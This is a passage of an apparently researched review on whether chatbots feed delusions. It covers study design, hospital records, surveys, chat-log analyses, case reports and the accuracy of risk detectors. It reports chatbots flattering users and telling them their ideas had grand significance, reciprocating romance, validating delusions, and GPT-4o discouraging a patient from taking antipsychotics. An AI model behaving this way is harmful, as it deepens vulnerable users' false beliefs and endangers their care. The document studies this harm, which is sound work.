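In the main analysis of Cheng and colleagues' live chat, flattery raised people's belief that they were in the right by 1.03 points. The published confidence interval implies a spread (the standard deviation of answers within each group) of about 1.6. These two figures give about 80 people.

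Suppose flattery raises ratings by 1.29 points among the half of participants who score high on some trait, and by 0.77 among the other half. The gap of 0.52 is half the size of the average effect, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. The gap is also estimated less precisely. Each group's effect comes from only half the sample, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one effect from the other adds their variances, which doubles it again. This quadruples the required sample a second time, so the experiment needs 4 × 4 = 16 times as many people, or about 1,250.

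If only one person in ten scores high, the estimate for that group is very imprecise, and the multiplier rises from 16 to about 44. The table applies the same calculation to three outcomes from the live chat, which had 800 participants. Trust here means belief in the chatbot's competence.

| Outcome | Average effect | To detect the average effect | To detect a moderator half that size | The same, if 1 in 10 score high |
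|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +1.03 | 80 | 1,250 | 3,500 |
| Trust in the chatbot | +0.43 | 340 | 5,400 | 15,000 |
| Willingness to repair | −0.49 | 480 | 7,600 | 21,000 |

Researchers need fewer people if they use everyone's exact score instead of splitting people into high and low. For a trait with a bell-shaped distribution, this cuts the numbers in the fourth column by about a third, but trust would still require about 3,400 people. With 800, the live chat experiment had roughly a one in four chance of detecting such a moderator of trust, and about one in twenty after correcting for all the traits tested. Its finding that no trait moderated trust therefore rules out only very strong moderators. Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle would not have done better, because its 557 people were spread over five chatbots.

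An unreliable test raises the required sample size further. If the beads task has a reliability of 0.5 (the invented figure used earlier), an experiment on JTC would need about twice as many people.

The table's last column is probably the most relevant to delusion-proneness, because only about 11 percent of healthy adults score above the average patient with delusions on the PDI. Careless participants can score high by clicking at random, and they are also unlikely to read the chatbot's replies closely, so they would make delusion-prone people look harder to influence than they are.

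The scale used to measure belief change can also hide a moderator or create one. Suppose an agreeable reply multiplies two people's odds on a false idea by 1.5. A person who was 50 percent sure rises to 60 percent, but a person who was 90 percent sure rises only to about 93. Delusion-prone people will often start out surer of strange ideas, so they would seem less susceptible in an analysis that uses percentage points, even though their log-odds change as much as anyone else's.

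Even a large experiment of this kind would not closely resemble the clinical cases, because its participants would chat for a few minutes and some effects may take days or weeks to appear. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied changes over time, but in people's social lives rather than their false beliefs. If long use of a chatbot makes friends seem like hard work, users may lose the people most likely to contradict them.

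Ordinary opinions are also a poor stand-in for delusions. Someone with a common view on gun control can find good arguments and like-minded people without a chatbot, while someone who believes that a receipt contains messages from a demon has neither. A trait such as aberrant salience might have no effect on ordinary opinions but a large effect on delusions.

### What would settle the question?

A decisive experiment would measure the traits at least a few weeks before any conversation, while participants were sleeping normally and not taking drugs. It would use the PDI, a beads task with several rounds, the short stories used to test for BADE, and checks for careless answers. The researchers would name one or two traits in advance so that they would not have to correct their statistics for testing twenty.

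The researchers would then invite everyone with a high PDI score and an equal number of people with ordinary scores. Participants would talk several times over a few weeks to a sycophantic chatbot or an impartial one, and a third group would discuss something unrelated, as the pet owners did in Rathje and colleagues' study. The researchers would need all three groups to tell whether a trait makes people sensitive to flattery or resistant to correction.

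After the last session, all participants would see strong evidence against the idea they had discussed. The researchers could then distinguish false beliefs that resist correction, as delusions do, from those that people give up at once.

If flattery's effect were as large as its effect on people's sense of being in the right, the experiment would need about 1,900 people across the three groups. Half of them would be high scorers, so if one volunteer in ten scored high enough, the researchers would have to screen about 9,500. That would be expensive but not unreasonable, since Boissin and colleagues started with 8,274 recruits. Only 1,997 of those finished, though, so a study lasting weeks would have to start with many more people. Adjusting for how sure each person was at the start would reduce the numbers needed, perhaps by half.

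Later versions could vary other chatbot features as well as flattery. *Playing with the dials of belief* suggests treating features such as a chatbot's persona and how much it remembers as adjustable settings, and predicts how these combine with the state of the user's brain. Testing each extra combination would require a larger sample, though.

Ethics is the harder obstacle, because the experiment would deliberately strengthen false beliefs in people selected for being prone to them. Existing studies have avoided this problem by choosing safe topics. Cheng and colleagues asked about relatively low-stakes conflicts, and *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* blocked its chatbots from discussing anything but its three topics. An ethics committee would probably also insist on excluding anyone with a history of psychosis or mania. These precautions are reasonable, but each makes the experiment less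 like the cases it is meant to explain.

Researchers usually protect participants by debriefing them, telling them afterwards that the chatbot's opinions were part of the experiment. But a debriefing is itself contrary evidence, so if BADE is real, the participants most likely to be harmed are also the most likely to discount it. Telling people about the flattery beforehand may be fairer, and it might not spoil the experiment, since warning labels did little to reduce a sycophantic chatbot's influence in the study described earlier.

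Two safer designs could answer part of the question. Researchers could add the PDI and a test of BADE to an experiment like that of Boissin and colleagues, in which the chatbot argues against a false belief the person already holds. This would show whether delusion-prone people respond less to correction, but not whether they respond more to agreement. Researchers could also recruit heavy users of a sycophantic chatbot and switch a random half to a less sycophantic version, so that nobody receives more flattery than before. If the switch helped high scorers more than low scorers, the trait would be a moderator.

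## Who are the people whose delusions have involved chatbots?

Nobody has run such an experiment, so the evidence about people who became deluded comes from hospital records, a survey, donated chat logs and case reports. In the largest set of records, most patients whose chatbot use seemed to worsen their psychosis were in their first psychotic episode. Lost sleep, drugs and mania recur in the case reports. None of these sources includes a test of how people weighed evidence before they fell ill.

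### First episodes at Vanderbilt

For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for AI-related keywords, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the remaining notes by hand. This left 73 patients. In 28 of them, chatbot use appeared to have made the psychosis worse. Another 17 had used chatbots harmlessly, for example to look up recipes. The other 28 had delusions that featured AI, but their clinicians had recorded no chatbot use.

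| | Chatbot use worsened the psychosis | Harmless chatbot use | Delusions about AI, no recorded chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 17 | 28 |
| In their first psychotic episode | 61% | 18% | 29% |
| Median age | 27.5 | 29 | 36.5 |
| Male | 68% | 88% | 50% |
| Earlier stay in a psychiatric hospital | 57% | 82% | 79% |
| Bipolar disorder with psychotic features | 25% | 18% | 11% |
| Schizophrenia | 25% | 47% | 18% |

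Twenty-eight patients in 40 months is about one every six weeks across the whole medical centre. That low rate may explain why John Torous never saw the wave of such patients that he told the Harvard Gazette he had expected in his Boston clinic. The 28 make up 0.013 percent of everyone who received care at Vanderbilt for any mental health problem, so the share among patients with psychosis must be higher. The 0.013 percent figure is hard to compare with OpenAI's estimate of how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, although Bergson and colleagues think the two converge.

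The 61 percent points to a period of risk that a person's medical history would not reveal, since asking these patients beforehand whether they had ever been psychotic would have missed 17 of the 28. In Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people in early psychosis find their experiences confusing and are "hungry for answers". They may ask a chatbot for an explanation that someone in a fourth episode may already have from a doctor.

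A first psychotic episode doesn't mean the person was previously well. The study's totals imply that at least 5 of the 17 first-episode patients had been in a psychiatric hospital before, presumably for something else, and that at least 14 had a history of psychiatric medication. Using the typology of Flathers and colleagues, the raters judged only 3 of the 28 to be catalyst cases, in which the chatbot set off symptoms in a healthy person. They classed 18 as amplifier cases and 6 as cases where the delusion was merely about AI. So they thought that in most of the first episodes, the psychosis was already under way when the chatbot made it worse.

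All three groups had psychosis, so the study can't show who is at risk among chatbot users in general. Differences in medical records could also explain the contrast between the groups. Long-term patients have far more notes than new patients, so their files are more likely to mention harmless chatbot use, such as asking for recipes. This would fill the harmless group with people who were well past their first episode. Age could also matter, because first episodes tend to happen in early adulthood and the median age of patients harmed by chatbots was nine years lower than that of patients with delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues did not adjust for age. With only 28 patients, the 61 percent figure is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 42 to 76.

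Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model. This timing suggests that the model may have contributed, but other factors could also explain it. More than half of the study period came after that date, when more people were using chatbots and more doctors had heard of chatbot-related delusions.

### The Danish records

The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions. His group later searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings. They found 126 patients with at least one note containing these terms, and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them. Delusions were the most common problem, in 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm and eating disorders. Another 32 patients seemed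 to use chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or for company.

Eleven of 54,000 patients is 0.02 percent, close to the Vanderbilt figure, but both numbers depend on what clinicians wrote down. Nobody routinely asked the Danish patients about chatbots. Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*, but accepts that part of the increase over time is probably due to staff becoming more aware of the technology.

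The 38 patients had a median age of 28, almost the same as the Vanderbilt cases, but the median for all the Danish patients was 27, so this is weak evidence that young people are more susceptible. Men seem over-represented, at 61 percent of the 38 compared with 48 percent of all patients. Privacy rules kept the researchers from describing individuals, so the records add cases but reveal little about who is susceptible.

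### What young adults report

Hospital records miss anyone who never sees a psychiatrist. Benjamin Buck and Anne Maheux surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025 for *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. They classified people as at elevated risk if they scored 20 or more for distress on the PQ-B, a screen for experiences that can precede psychosis. Twenty-eight percent of the sample met that threshold, far more than will ever develop a psychotic disorder.

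About 90 percent of the elevated-risk group had used generative AI, as had 88 percent of the low-risk group, but the groups differed in how they used it.

| Among people who had used generative AI | Elevated risk (241) | Low risk (605) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it several times a day | 22% | 10% | 2.6 |
| Start six or more conversations a day | 18% | 9% | 2.1 |
| Usually spend over 30 minutes per session | 13% | 10% | 1.3 (could be chance) |
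| See it as a therapist | 46% | 22% | 3.1 |
| See it as a friend | 51% | 29% | 2.5 |
| See it as a romantic partner | 7% | 3% | 2.6 |

Among people at elevated risk, 22% used AI several times a day, compared with 10% of others. They were therefore 2.2 times as likely to use it that often, a smaller difference than the odds ratio of about 2.6 might suggest. Their sessions were more frequent but not clearly longer, which is a little surprising if the danger lies in very long conversations.

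PQ-B distress correlated at 0.33 with using AI for emotional support, which accounts for about 11 percent of the variation. The correlations with using it for chores (0.15) and for learning (0.14) were weaker. This fits the idea that vulnerable people seek out chatbots for comfort. However, the score measures how distressed people are by odd experiences, and people who are distressed for any reason, such as anxiety or loneliness, may both give higher ratings and want more support, which could produce the same correlation.

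Buck and Maheux also wrote a questionnaire, the Generative AI Aberrant Thoughts and Experiences Scale. It has 16 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some describe possible delusions about AI, such as "AI tries to control my behavior". Others describe using AI in ways that might keep an existing delusion going, such as "AI provides me facts about how others are working to harm me". Seventeen percent of the elevated-risk group agreed with that statement, compared with 3 percent of the low-risk group.

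The average total was 36 in the elevated-risk group and 26 in the low-risk group, or about 2.3 and 1.6 per statement. Even the elevated-risk group therefore disagreed with most of the statements. Both groups agreed most with the statement that AI systems are at their core an attempt by powerful people to control the world, and many people without psychosis hold a similar political opinion.

The scale measures agreement at one moment, not how firmly people hold a belief, whether they would give it up, or whether they held it before they first used a chatbot. Its correlation of 0.40 with PQ-B distress is also hard to interpret, because both questionnaires include questions about suspicion and special meanings. Within the low-risk group, the correlation was only 0.11.

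The PQ-B also would not have identified everyone who reported such experiences. Of the 98 people who agreed that AI had shown them how others were trying to control their actions, 37 were in the low-risk group.

### Inside the conversations

Chat logs, unlike the survey, show the order in which things were said. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of them came through the Human Line Project, a support group for such users, and journalists referred some of the others. A language model labelled each message using 28 categories, and its labels matched the majority view of human raters 78 percent of the time in a test sample.

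The most common themes were pseudoscientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel, and the idea that the AI was sentient. Each appeared in 9 of the 19 logs. Only 3 people felt watched, so markers of paranoia might miss many of these users.

All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and all expressed friendship or romantic feelings towards it. The chatbots encouraged this, telling users in 37.5 percent of replies that they or their ideas had grand significance. They were also 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest soon after the user had done so. Conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after either side expressed romantic interest. This may be because romance kept people talking, or because people turned to it when they were already absorbed in the conversation.

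Only four of the people in the logs gave any demographic details (three men and a woman, aged 30 to 55). Moore and colleagues also left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, which was sensible for their purpose but leaves no unaffected users for comparison.

Mehta and colleagues used essentially the same logs to estimate how much users and chatbots influenced each other. They separated four routes by which one delusional message makes later ones more likely: the user influences the chatbot, the chatbot influences the user, and each influences their own later messages. The last column of the table gives their average for each route, converted into a multiplier on the odds that a message endorses a delusion.

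| Influence | Messages until it halves | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.5 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 | × 1.5 |
| User on their own later messages | 2.4 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.5 | × 3.0 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded so fast that it contributed least overall. Mehta and colleagues also tried a simpler model in which the chatbot echoes the user but doesn't influence them, and it fitted the logs significantly worse.

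This supports the feedback loop in real conversations but doesn't prove it. Suppose a user slides into mania over one sleepless night, and both their messages and the chatbot's replies grow stranger by the hour. A delusional reply will then tend to come before a delusional message even if the mania is driving both. Mehta and colleagues accept that such unmeasured causes could distort the model's results.

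The model also gives a rare estimate of how much real users differ. A user one standard deviation below the group average would endorse a delusion in about 2 percent of messages without any influence from earlier messages, compared with about 12 percent for a user one standard deviation above it. The chatbot's influence also varied, and was about three times as strong (in log-odds) for a user one standard deviation above average as for a user one standard deviation below. If that gap is real, something moderates the chatbot's effect.

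The variation may not be real, or may be smaller than it appears. Mehta and colleagues warn that an estimate of variation based on 19 people is unreliable, and their confidence interval runs from a twofold to a sixfold gap. They were also struck by how much less users varied in this respect than in their influence on the chatbot. Nobody had measured these people's traits, so the variation can't be linked to any trait.

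### Sleep, drugs and mania

Case reports give more detail about what was going on in a person's life. Besides the cases described earlier, *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a man who worked longer and longer hours with AI tools and came to believe that unseen forces were targeting him because of this work. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a teenager in treatment for a first psychotic episode whose chatbot became his main confidant.

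| Source | Person | Earlier psychiatric history | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierre and colleagues | Woman, 26 (Ms. A) | Depression, anxiety and ADHD, but no psychosis or mania | Sleepless nights; a prescribed stimulant |
| Shah and Morrin | Man in his thirties | None | Psychedelic mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol; about 5 hours' sleep in six nights |
| Caldwell and Ho | Man, 41 | Drug-induced psychosis | Minimal sleep; cannabis and anabolic steroids |
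| Palaniyappan and Krishnadas | Man, 19 | Social anxiety | Psychosis already under way; most evenings alone |
| Treuer and Incze | Woman, 30 | None | Badly short of sleep; unhappy in her marriage |

Four of the five were short of sleep, and three were taking drugs or a stimulant. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* found that the same factors, along with earlier psychiatric illness and prolonged AI use, recurred across what it calls 35 cases. That number should be read with care because the "cases" include opinion articles and whole studies, such as a survey of 1,004 Chinese students and the Danish study of 38 patients.

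Shah and Morrin's patient is the strongest evidence that temporary states can make someone susceptible. He had used AI at home and at work for several years and considered it reliable. Then he took a large dose of mushrooms with other drugs, barely slept for a week and came to believe that his brain had been perfected. GPT-4o told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." It advised him to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan, but discouraged him from taking his prescribed antipsychotic. In hospital, staff restored his sleep and his care plan banned ChatGPT. His grandiose ideas receded within about two weeks.

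His lasting traits presumably changed little during his years of regular chatbot use. If they had been enough to make a chatbot dangerous to him, he should have had trouble sooner. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs a likelier cause of his illness than the chatbot, whose contribution they call speculative.

Ms. A's relapse, which followed lost sleep and a stimulant but involved little encouragement from her chatbot, points the same way.

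Many people take drugs or go without sleep, but few of them develop delusions. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* gives the usual clinical view that psychosis often begins when a trigger, such as a strong drug or a bereavement, meets an underlying vulnerability. On that view, a trait helps determine whether someone becomes ill, and a state determines when. But the trait could be a family risk of bipolar disorder rather than a habit of reasoning, and the beads task would not detect that.

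The hospital records only partly match the case reports. One of the 28 Vanderbilt patients had a main diagnosis of substance-induced psychosis, while seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features. Doctors may be more likely to publish cases that involve a dramatic drug binge, or drugs and lost sleep may have contributed to many of the 28 cases without becoming the diagnosis. The records study reports no figures on sleep, so it can't show which explanation is right.

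Isolation is harder to classify because it can last for years or begin with the illness. ScienceAlert points out that loneliness raises the risk of psychosis, and that a chatbot may displace the human company that would relieve it. But isolation can't be necessary for these delusions, because Shah and Morrin's patient had a partner and a friend, who took him to the emergency department. He says he ignored their advice in favour of the chatbot's.

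Early psychosis doesn't fit the division between traits and states. It may develop over months, so a high PDI or PQ-B score that seems to predict delusions may instead reflect the first symptoms of psychosis.

### Which came first?

The teenager treated by Palaniyappan and Krishnadas was already psychotic when he began spending his evenings with a chatbot. He believed that online media were sending him coded messages for a "mission". The chatbot then made things worse by supporting his fears about medication. He improved after his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection and helped him reconnect with other people.

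This is reverse causation, where the supposed effect produces the supposed cause, and it could account for most of what Buck and Maheux found. People frightened by strange experiences might well consult a chatbot several times a day and start to think of it as a therapist. As Buck and Maheux acknowledge, the survey results would look the same if heavy use had caused the strange experiences, or if something else, such as insomnia, had caused both. Repeating the survey every few months would only partly help, because someone might turn to a chatbot over a vague unease that no questionnaire had yet picked up. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists disrupted sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people as harms that may come before an obvious crisis, but they may equally be its first signs.

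Chatbot use and psychosis would sometimes overlap by coincidence. Michigan Medicine cites RAND data showing that 22 percent of Americans aged 18 to 21, the peak years for psychosis to begin, use generative AI for mental health advice. Even if chatbots had no effect on anyone, roughly a fifth of people who became psychotic at that age would have been asking one about their mental health, and doctors would find troubling conversations on many of their phones.

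### How cases come to light

The way researchers hear about cases affects which kinds of people they hear about. A reporter has good reason to prefer an accountant with no history of mental illness to a patient with long-standing schizophrenia, because the accountant's story is more surprising. A psychiatric hospital is more likely to see the patient with schizophrenia. This could explain some of the disagreement over whether chatbots make healthy people delusional or mostly worsen existing illness.

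Donated chat logs have a more awkward bias. People usually join a support group for those harmed by chatbots only after accepting that they were harmed, which means giving up the delusion or at least doubting it. Users who dismiss all contrary evidence would still believe in their discovery and see no reason to donate their logs. If a bias against disconfirmatory evidence (BADE) makes people susceptible, the most severe cases of it are probably missing from the logs. Relatives donated some logs, which may reduce the problem.

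Selection can also create patterns that don't exist outside the sample. Suppose people end up in hospital if they have either a strong predisposition to psychosis or a fortnight of drugs, sleeplessness and all-night chatting. Nearly all the patients with little predisposition will then have had such a fortnight, because otherwise they wouldn't have been admitted. Within the hospital, some cases will seem to be due to predisposition and others to circumstances, even if in the wider population the two are unrelated or make each other worse.

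### Why nobody measured reasoning

None of these studies or case reports gives a score for jumping to conclusions (JTC) or BADE. Doctors do not give patients the beads task used to measure JTC, so the hospital records don't contain its results. Buck and Maheux could have added a reasoning task to their online survey, but they were studying how people at risk use AI, not why some are more easily persuaded.

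Testing patients now would come too late, because the illness and its treatment would affect their scores. Researchers need a large group of people who took such tests for another reason, years before chatbots became common. They could then check which people in the group later developed delusions involving chatbots. Hospital cases are so rare that even a group of 100,000 might contain only a few dozen, and researchers would still need to compare those with heavy users who came to no harm.

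The chat logs offer a partial substitute. Moore and colleagues have a category for replies in which the chatbot dismisses evidence against the user's view, but none for messages in which the user does so. Mehta and colleagues modelled only replies that endorsed delusions, and suggest studying refusals and corrections next. If researchers marked every point at which a chatbot disagreed, they could see whether the user softened the claim, argued or started a new conversation. This would measure BADE in real chatbot conversations, on a subject the person cares about. The part of each log before any delusion appears would be the most useful, because how someone responds to being corrected about a recipe or a line of code might predict how they will respond to correction later.

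## Could a chatbot tell who is at risk, and how often would it be wrong?

A chatbot company doesn't know how its users would do on the beads task, but it does have their conversations. Software could use these to infer a lasting trait, such as delusion-proneness, from the way a person writes, ideally before anything has gone wrong. It could also detect delusional content in the current conversation. For the man who asked ChatGPT to check a food receipt for hidden messages, inferring the trait would mean finding signs of it in his earlier, ordinary questions, while detecting delusional content would only mean recognising the receipt question as a warning sign.

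There is little evidence that language models can do the first task, but they can do the second moderately well. For both, so few users are affected that even an accurate detector would mostly flag people who are fine.

### Inferring a trait from someone's words

Psychosis can make speech loosely connected and hard to follow, and software can measure some of this. The scoping review *Natural Language Processing and Schizophrenia* describes a study of 133 Spanish speakers in which language measures distinguished patients with schizophrenia from healthy people with 86 percent accuracy.

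Software can also pick out some people who are not yet ill. In *Natural language processing in at-risk mental states*, researchers screened 4,500 residents of São Paulo and analysed the speech of 60 people with early warning signs of psychosis and 73 without. The software's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates in the two groups) was 86 percent. According to *Machine Learning and Non-Affective Psychosis*, another program was 83 percent accurate at predicting which high-risk people would develop psychosis in one sample and 79 percent accurate in a second.

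These programs compared groups that clinicians had already distinguished. Traits in the general population are harder to detect. *Towards a scalable approach to assess speech organization across the psychosis-spectrum* found that people with more delusional ideation strayed further from the topic, but no other measure of meaning or grammar was related to delusional ideation. In a second sample, people high and low in schizotypy differed on only one measure, and only when software transcribed the recordings. With so many measures, one such difference could easily arise by chance.

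Chatbot users also type, edit and paste, which removes much of what these programs measure. Language models can use the content instead, but they seem to need answers to the right questions. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025), they rated patients' symptoms from structured interviews nearly as reliably as human experts did, but underestimated symptoms from open conversation, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. Inferring even ordinary personality traits such as extraversion from text is an unsolved problem, according to *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025).

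### Noticing delusional content

Mehta and colleagues used a language model to label delusional messages in donated chat logs. They counted a message as delusional if the writer seemed to believe something impossible or highly implausible, and excluded jokes, stories and figures of speech. The model found 80 percent of the user messages that human raters considered delusional, but a third of the messages it flagged were false alarms. The raters themselves agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so no detector could have matched all of them.

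The model did slightly better on the chatbot's messages, where a quarter of its flags were false alarms. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) also used language models to judge chatbot replies, for example on whether they validated a delusion. The best judge agreed well with the human consensus (a kappa of 0.75). But all the replies were to messages based on psychiatric case descriptions, so we can't tell from this result how often a model would see delusions in a healthy person's messages.

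A chatbot might also recognise a delusion without being asked to look for one. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tested this by sending the same 30 messages, one a day, to fifteen models in late 2025. The imaginary user is stressed, isolated and short of sleep. On day 1 he asks whether companies track his data. On day 10 he wonders whether someone is targeting people like him, and by day 18 he suspects that other people's doubts are evidence of manipulation. On day 30 he asks the chatbot whether it is his ally.

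Four psychology students rated how each reply treated the user's messages, from simple questions about technology to signs of a mental health problem.

| Model | First treated the messages as a mental health problem | Did so consistently from | Days it advised stepping away from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 5 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Days 5–6 | Days 9–10 | 23–24 |
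| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Day 21 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | Day 24 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 | Days 21–24 | Days 22–27 | 1–9 |
| Claude Opus 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | Never | 0–2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never | 0 |

Four models answered all 30 messages without ever treating them as a sign of illness, even though their replies became more emotionally supportive as the user got worse. Another six recognised a problem only from day 21, when the user starts asking whether the chatbot itself is special. That idea may be easier to recognise as a delusion than a worry about surveillance, since companies do track people. Both GPT-5.1 models came to treat the user as unwell but never suggested that he take a break from the chatbot.

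The study measured only how quickly models recognised a user who was becoming psychotic. It had no script in which a healthy user worries about privacy, so it can't show how often the quickest models raise false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 first recognised a problem on day 3, when the user wrote that he slept badly and "kept thinking about being watched through my devices". Many healthy people could write that, and Sterna and colleagues call this model's response premature.

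Each model also had only one conversation, in which the user's messages stayed the same whatever the model replied. Nobody asked the models whether the user seemed unwell, and some that never raised the subject might have answered yes.

### How many users show signs?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the best-known estimate, that about 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01 percent of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Shah and Morrin convert the first figure to 560,000 people a week.

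OpenAI made the estimate by writing detailed guides to what such conversations look like, having outside clinicians review the guides, and measuring how often real conversations matched them. It calls the result an initial analysis that may change substantially, and warns that small differences in method have a large effect on figures this low. OpenAI appears not to have published a newer estimate.

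The announcement doesn't give the detector's error rates. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 healthy user in 1,000, false alarms would come to 0.1 percent of users, more than the entire 0.07 percent estimate. So either the detector flagged far fewer healthy users than that, or OpenAI corrected for its errors, or many of the 0.07 percent were healthy. The true figure could also be higher if the detector missed many people.

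*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, looked for a broader kind of vulnerability in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated how vulnerable the user seemed in the rest. About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, which includes suicidal crises, abuse and collapsing finances as well as psychosis. This rating mostly measures people's circumstances, so it reveals little about how they reason.

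Conversations with more vulnerable users were also more likely to contain replies that could distort the user's view of reality or take over their decisions. This is consistent with vulnerable people being easier to mislead, but the same model rated both the user's vulnerability and the replies from the same transcript, so a conversation that sounded dramatic could have scored high on both.

Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with one person's ratings of 50 English conversations. The two matched exactly in 74 percent of conversations and were within one level of each other in 96 percent. That agreement is respectable, but 50 conversations are far too few to measure rare errors. Even if all 50 people had been fine and the model had flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 6 percent, which is 18 times the rate of severe vulnerability it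 was supposed to measure.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose that OpenAI's estimate is right, so that 700 of every million weekly users are affected and 999,300 are not. A detector's sensitivity is the share of affected people it flags, and its specificity is the share of unaffected people it leaves alone. With a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent, it flags 630 affected users and 9,993 others. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really are affected, is

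630 / (630 + 9,993) = 6%

| Specificity | Affected users flagged | Affected users missed | Other users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 630 | 70 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 70 | 999 | 39% |
| 99.99% | 630 | 70 | 100 | 86% |

With 800 million weekly users, the number used for Shah and Morrin's figure, a detector with 99 percent specificity would wrongly flag about 8 million people a week. Even if it caught every affected user, only 7 percent of its flags would be right. The share of correct flags depends far more on how rarely the detector flags healthy people than on how many affected users it catches.

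Published accuracy figures can hide this. *AI Psychosis* (2026) trained a classifier on 3,000 Reddit posts, half of them from forums where people discuss delusions. On a test set, 94 percent of its flags were right, but its scores imply that it also flagged between 2 and 6 percent of ordinary posts. With the same error rates among ChatGPT users, only 1 to 3 percent of its flags would be right. The classifier was accurate enough for its purpose, which was to compare simulated conversations.

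A second check can remove most of the wrong flags. If another detector with the same accuracy but unrelated errors were run on everyone flagged in the table's first row, 567 of the 630 affected users would still be flagged, along with only 100 of the others. The share of correct flags would rise from 6 to 85 percent.

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, found a real but smaller improvement when they used two stages to detect risky chatbot behaviour, such as claiming to be conscious or promising to always agree with the user. In conversations with the companion chatbot Replika, about 38 percent of a simple classifier's flags were right, rising to 76 percent after a language model checked them, though both estimates are rough. Real detectors probably fall short of the ideal because they often misjudge the same messages.

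Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft think companies should monitor the chatbot instead of the user. A false alarm would then only be a mistake about a chatbot's reply, and nobody would have to guess at a user's mental state. They warn against using the resulting flags to judge individual users.

### The same sums for a trait

Delusion-proneness is in one respect easier to detect than psychosis, because it is much more common. But the known markers are only weakly linked to it. The older of the two beads-task meta-analyses found a correlation of 0.10 between haste and delusion-proneness, and the newer one found no meaningful link.

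If the correlation is 0.10, the more generous figure, and both traits follow a bell curve, about 13 of every 1,000 people would be in both the hastiest tenth and the most delusion-prone tenth. If the traits were unrelated, about 10 would be. A company that flagged the hastiest 100 people to find the 100 most delusion-prone would therefore flag about 87 people wrongly and miss about 87 of those it was looking for.

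A stronger marker would be more accurate, but not accurate enough to identify which individuals are at risk. The overlap is 22 people with a correlation of 0.3, and 32 with a correlation of 0.5.

These figures assume that everyone has taken the test, but a chatbot would have to guess how hasty its users are from what they write. If its guesses correlated at 0.5 with their actual haste (an invented and probably optimistic figure), the correlation with delusion-proneness would fall to 0.05, and fewer than 12 people would be in both groups. Most delusion-prone people never develop a psychotic illness, so most of the users it flagged correctly wouldn't either.

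### Who would be wrongly flagged?

**Novelists and role-players** write delusional dialogue on purpose. Sharma and colleagues told their model not to count fiction when it rated distortions of reality, yet it still rated a group of role-play conversations about suicidal or abused characters as showing moderate vulnerability. They note that it was unclear what these stories meant to the users personally, two of whom briefly mentioned their own distress. Akpinar and colleagues found a similar problem with Replika. A language model often flagged the chatbot for claiming to have a body, and 77 percent of those replies contained actions written between asterisks, a common role-play convention.

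**Religious believers** may sincerely say things that look like symptoms. The instructions in *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (2026) include a sample diary entry that begins, "God told me I am chosen to save humanity", and label this as both a religious and a grandiose delusion. The labels are reasonable for the whole entry, which goes on to describe a government plot, but a model could learn to flag a much more ordinary sense of calling.

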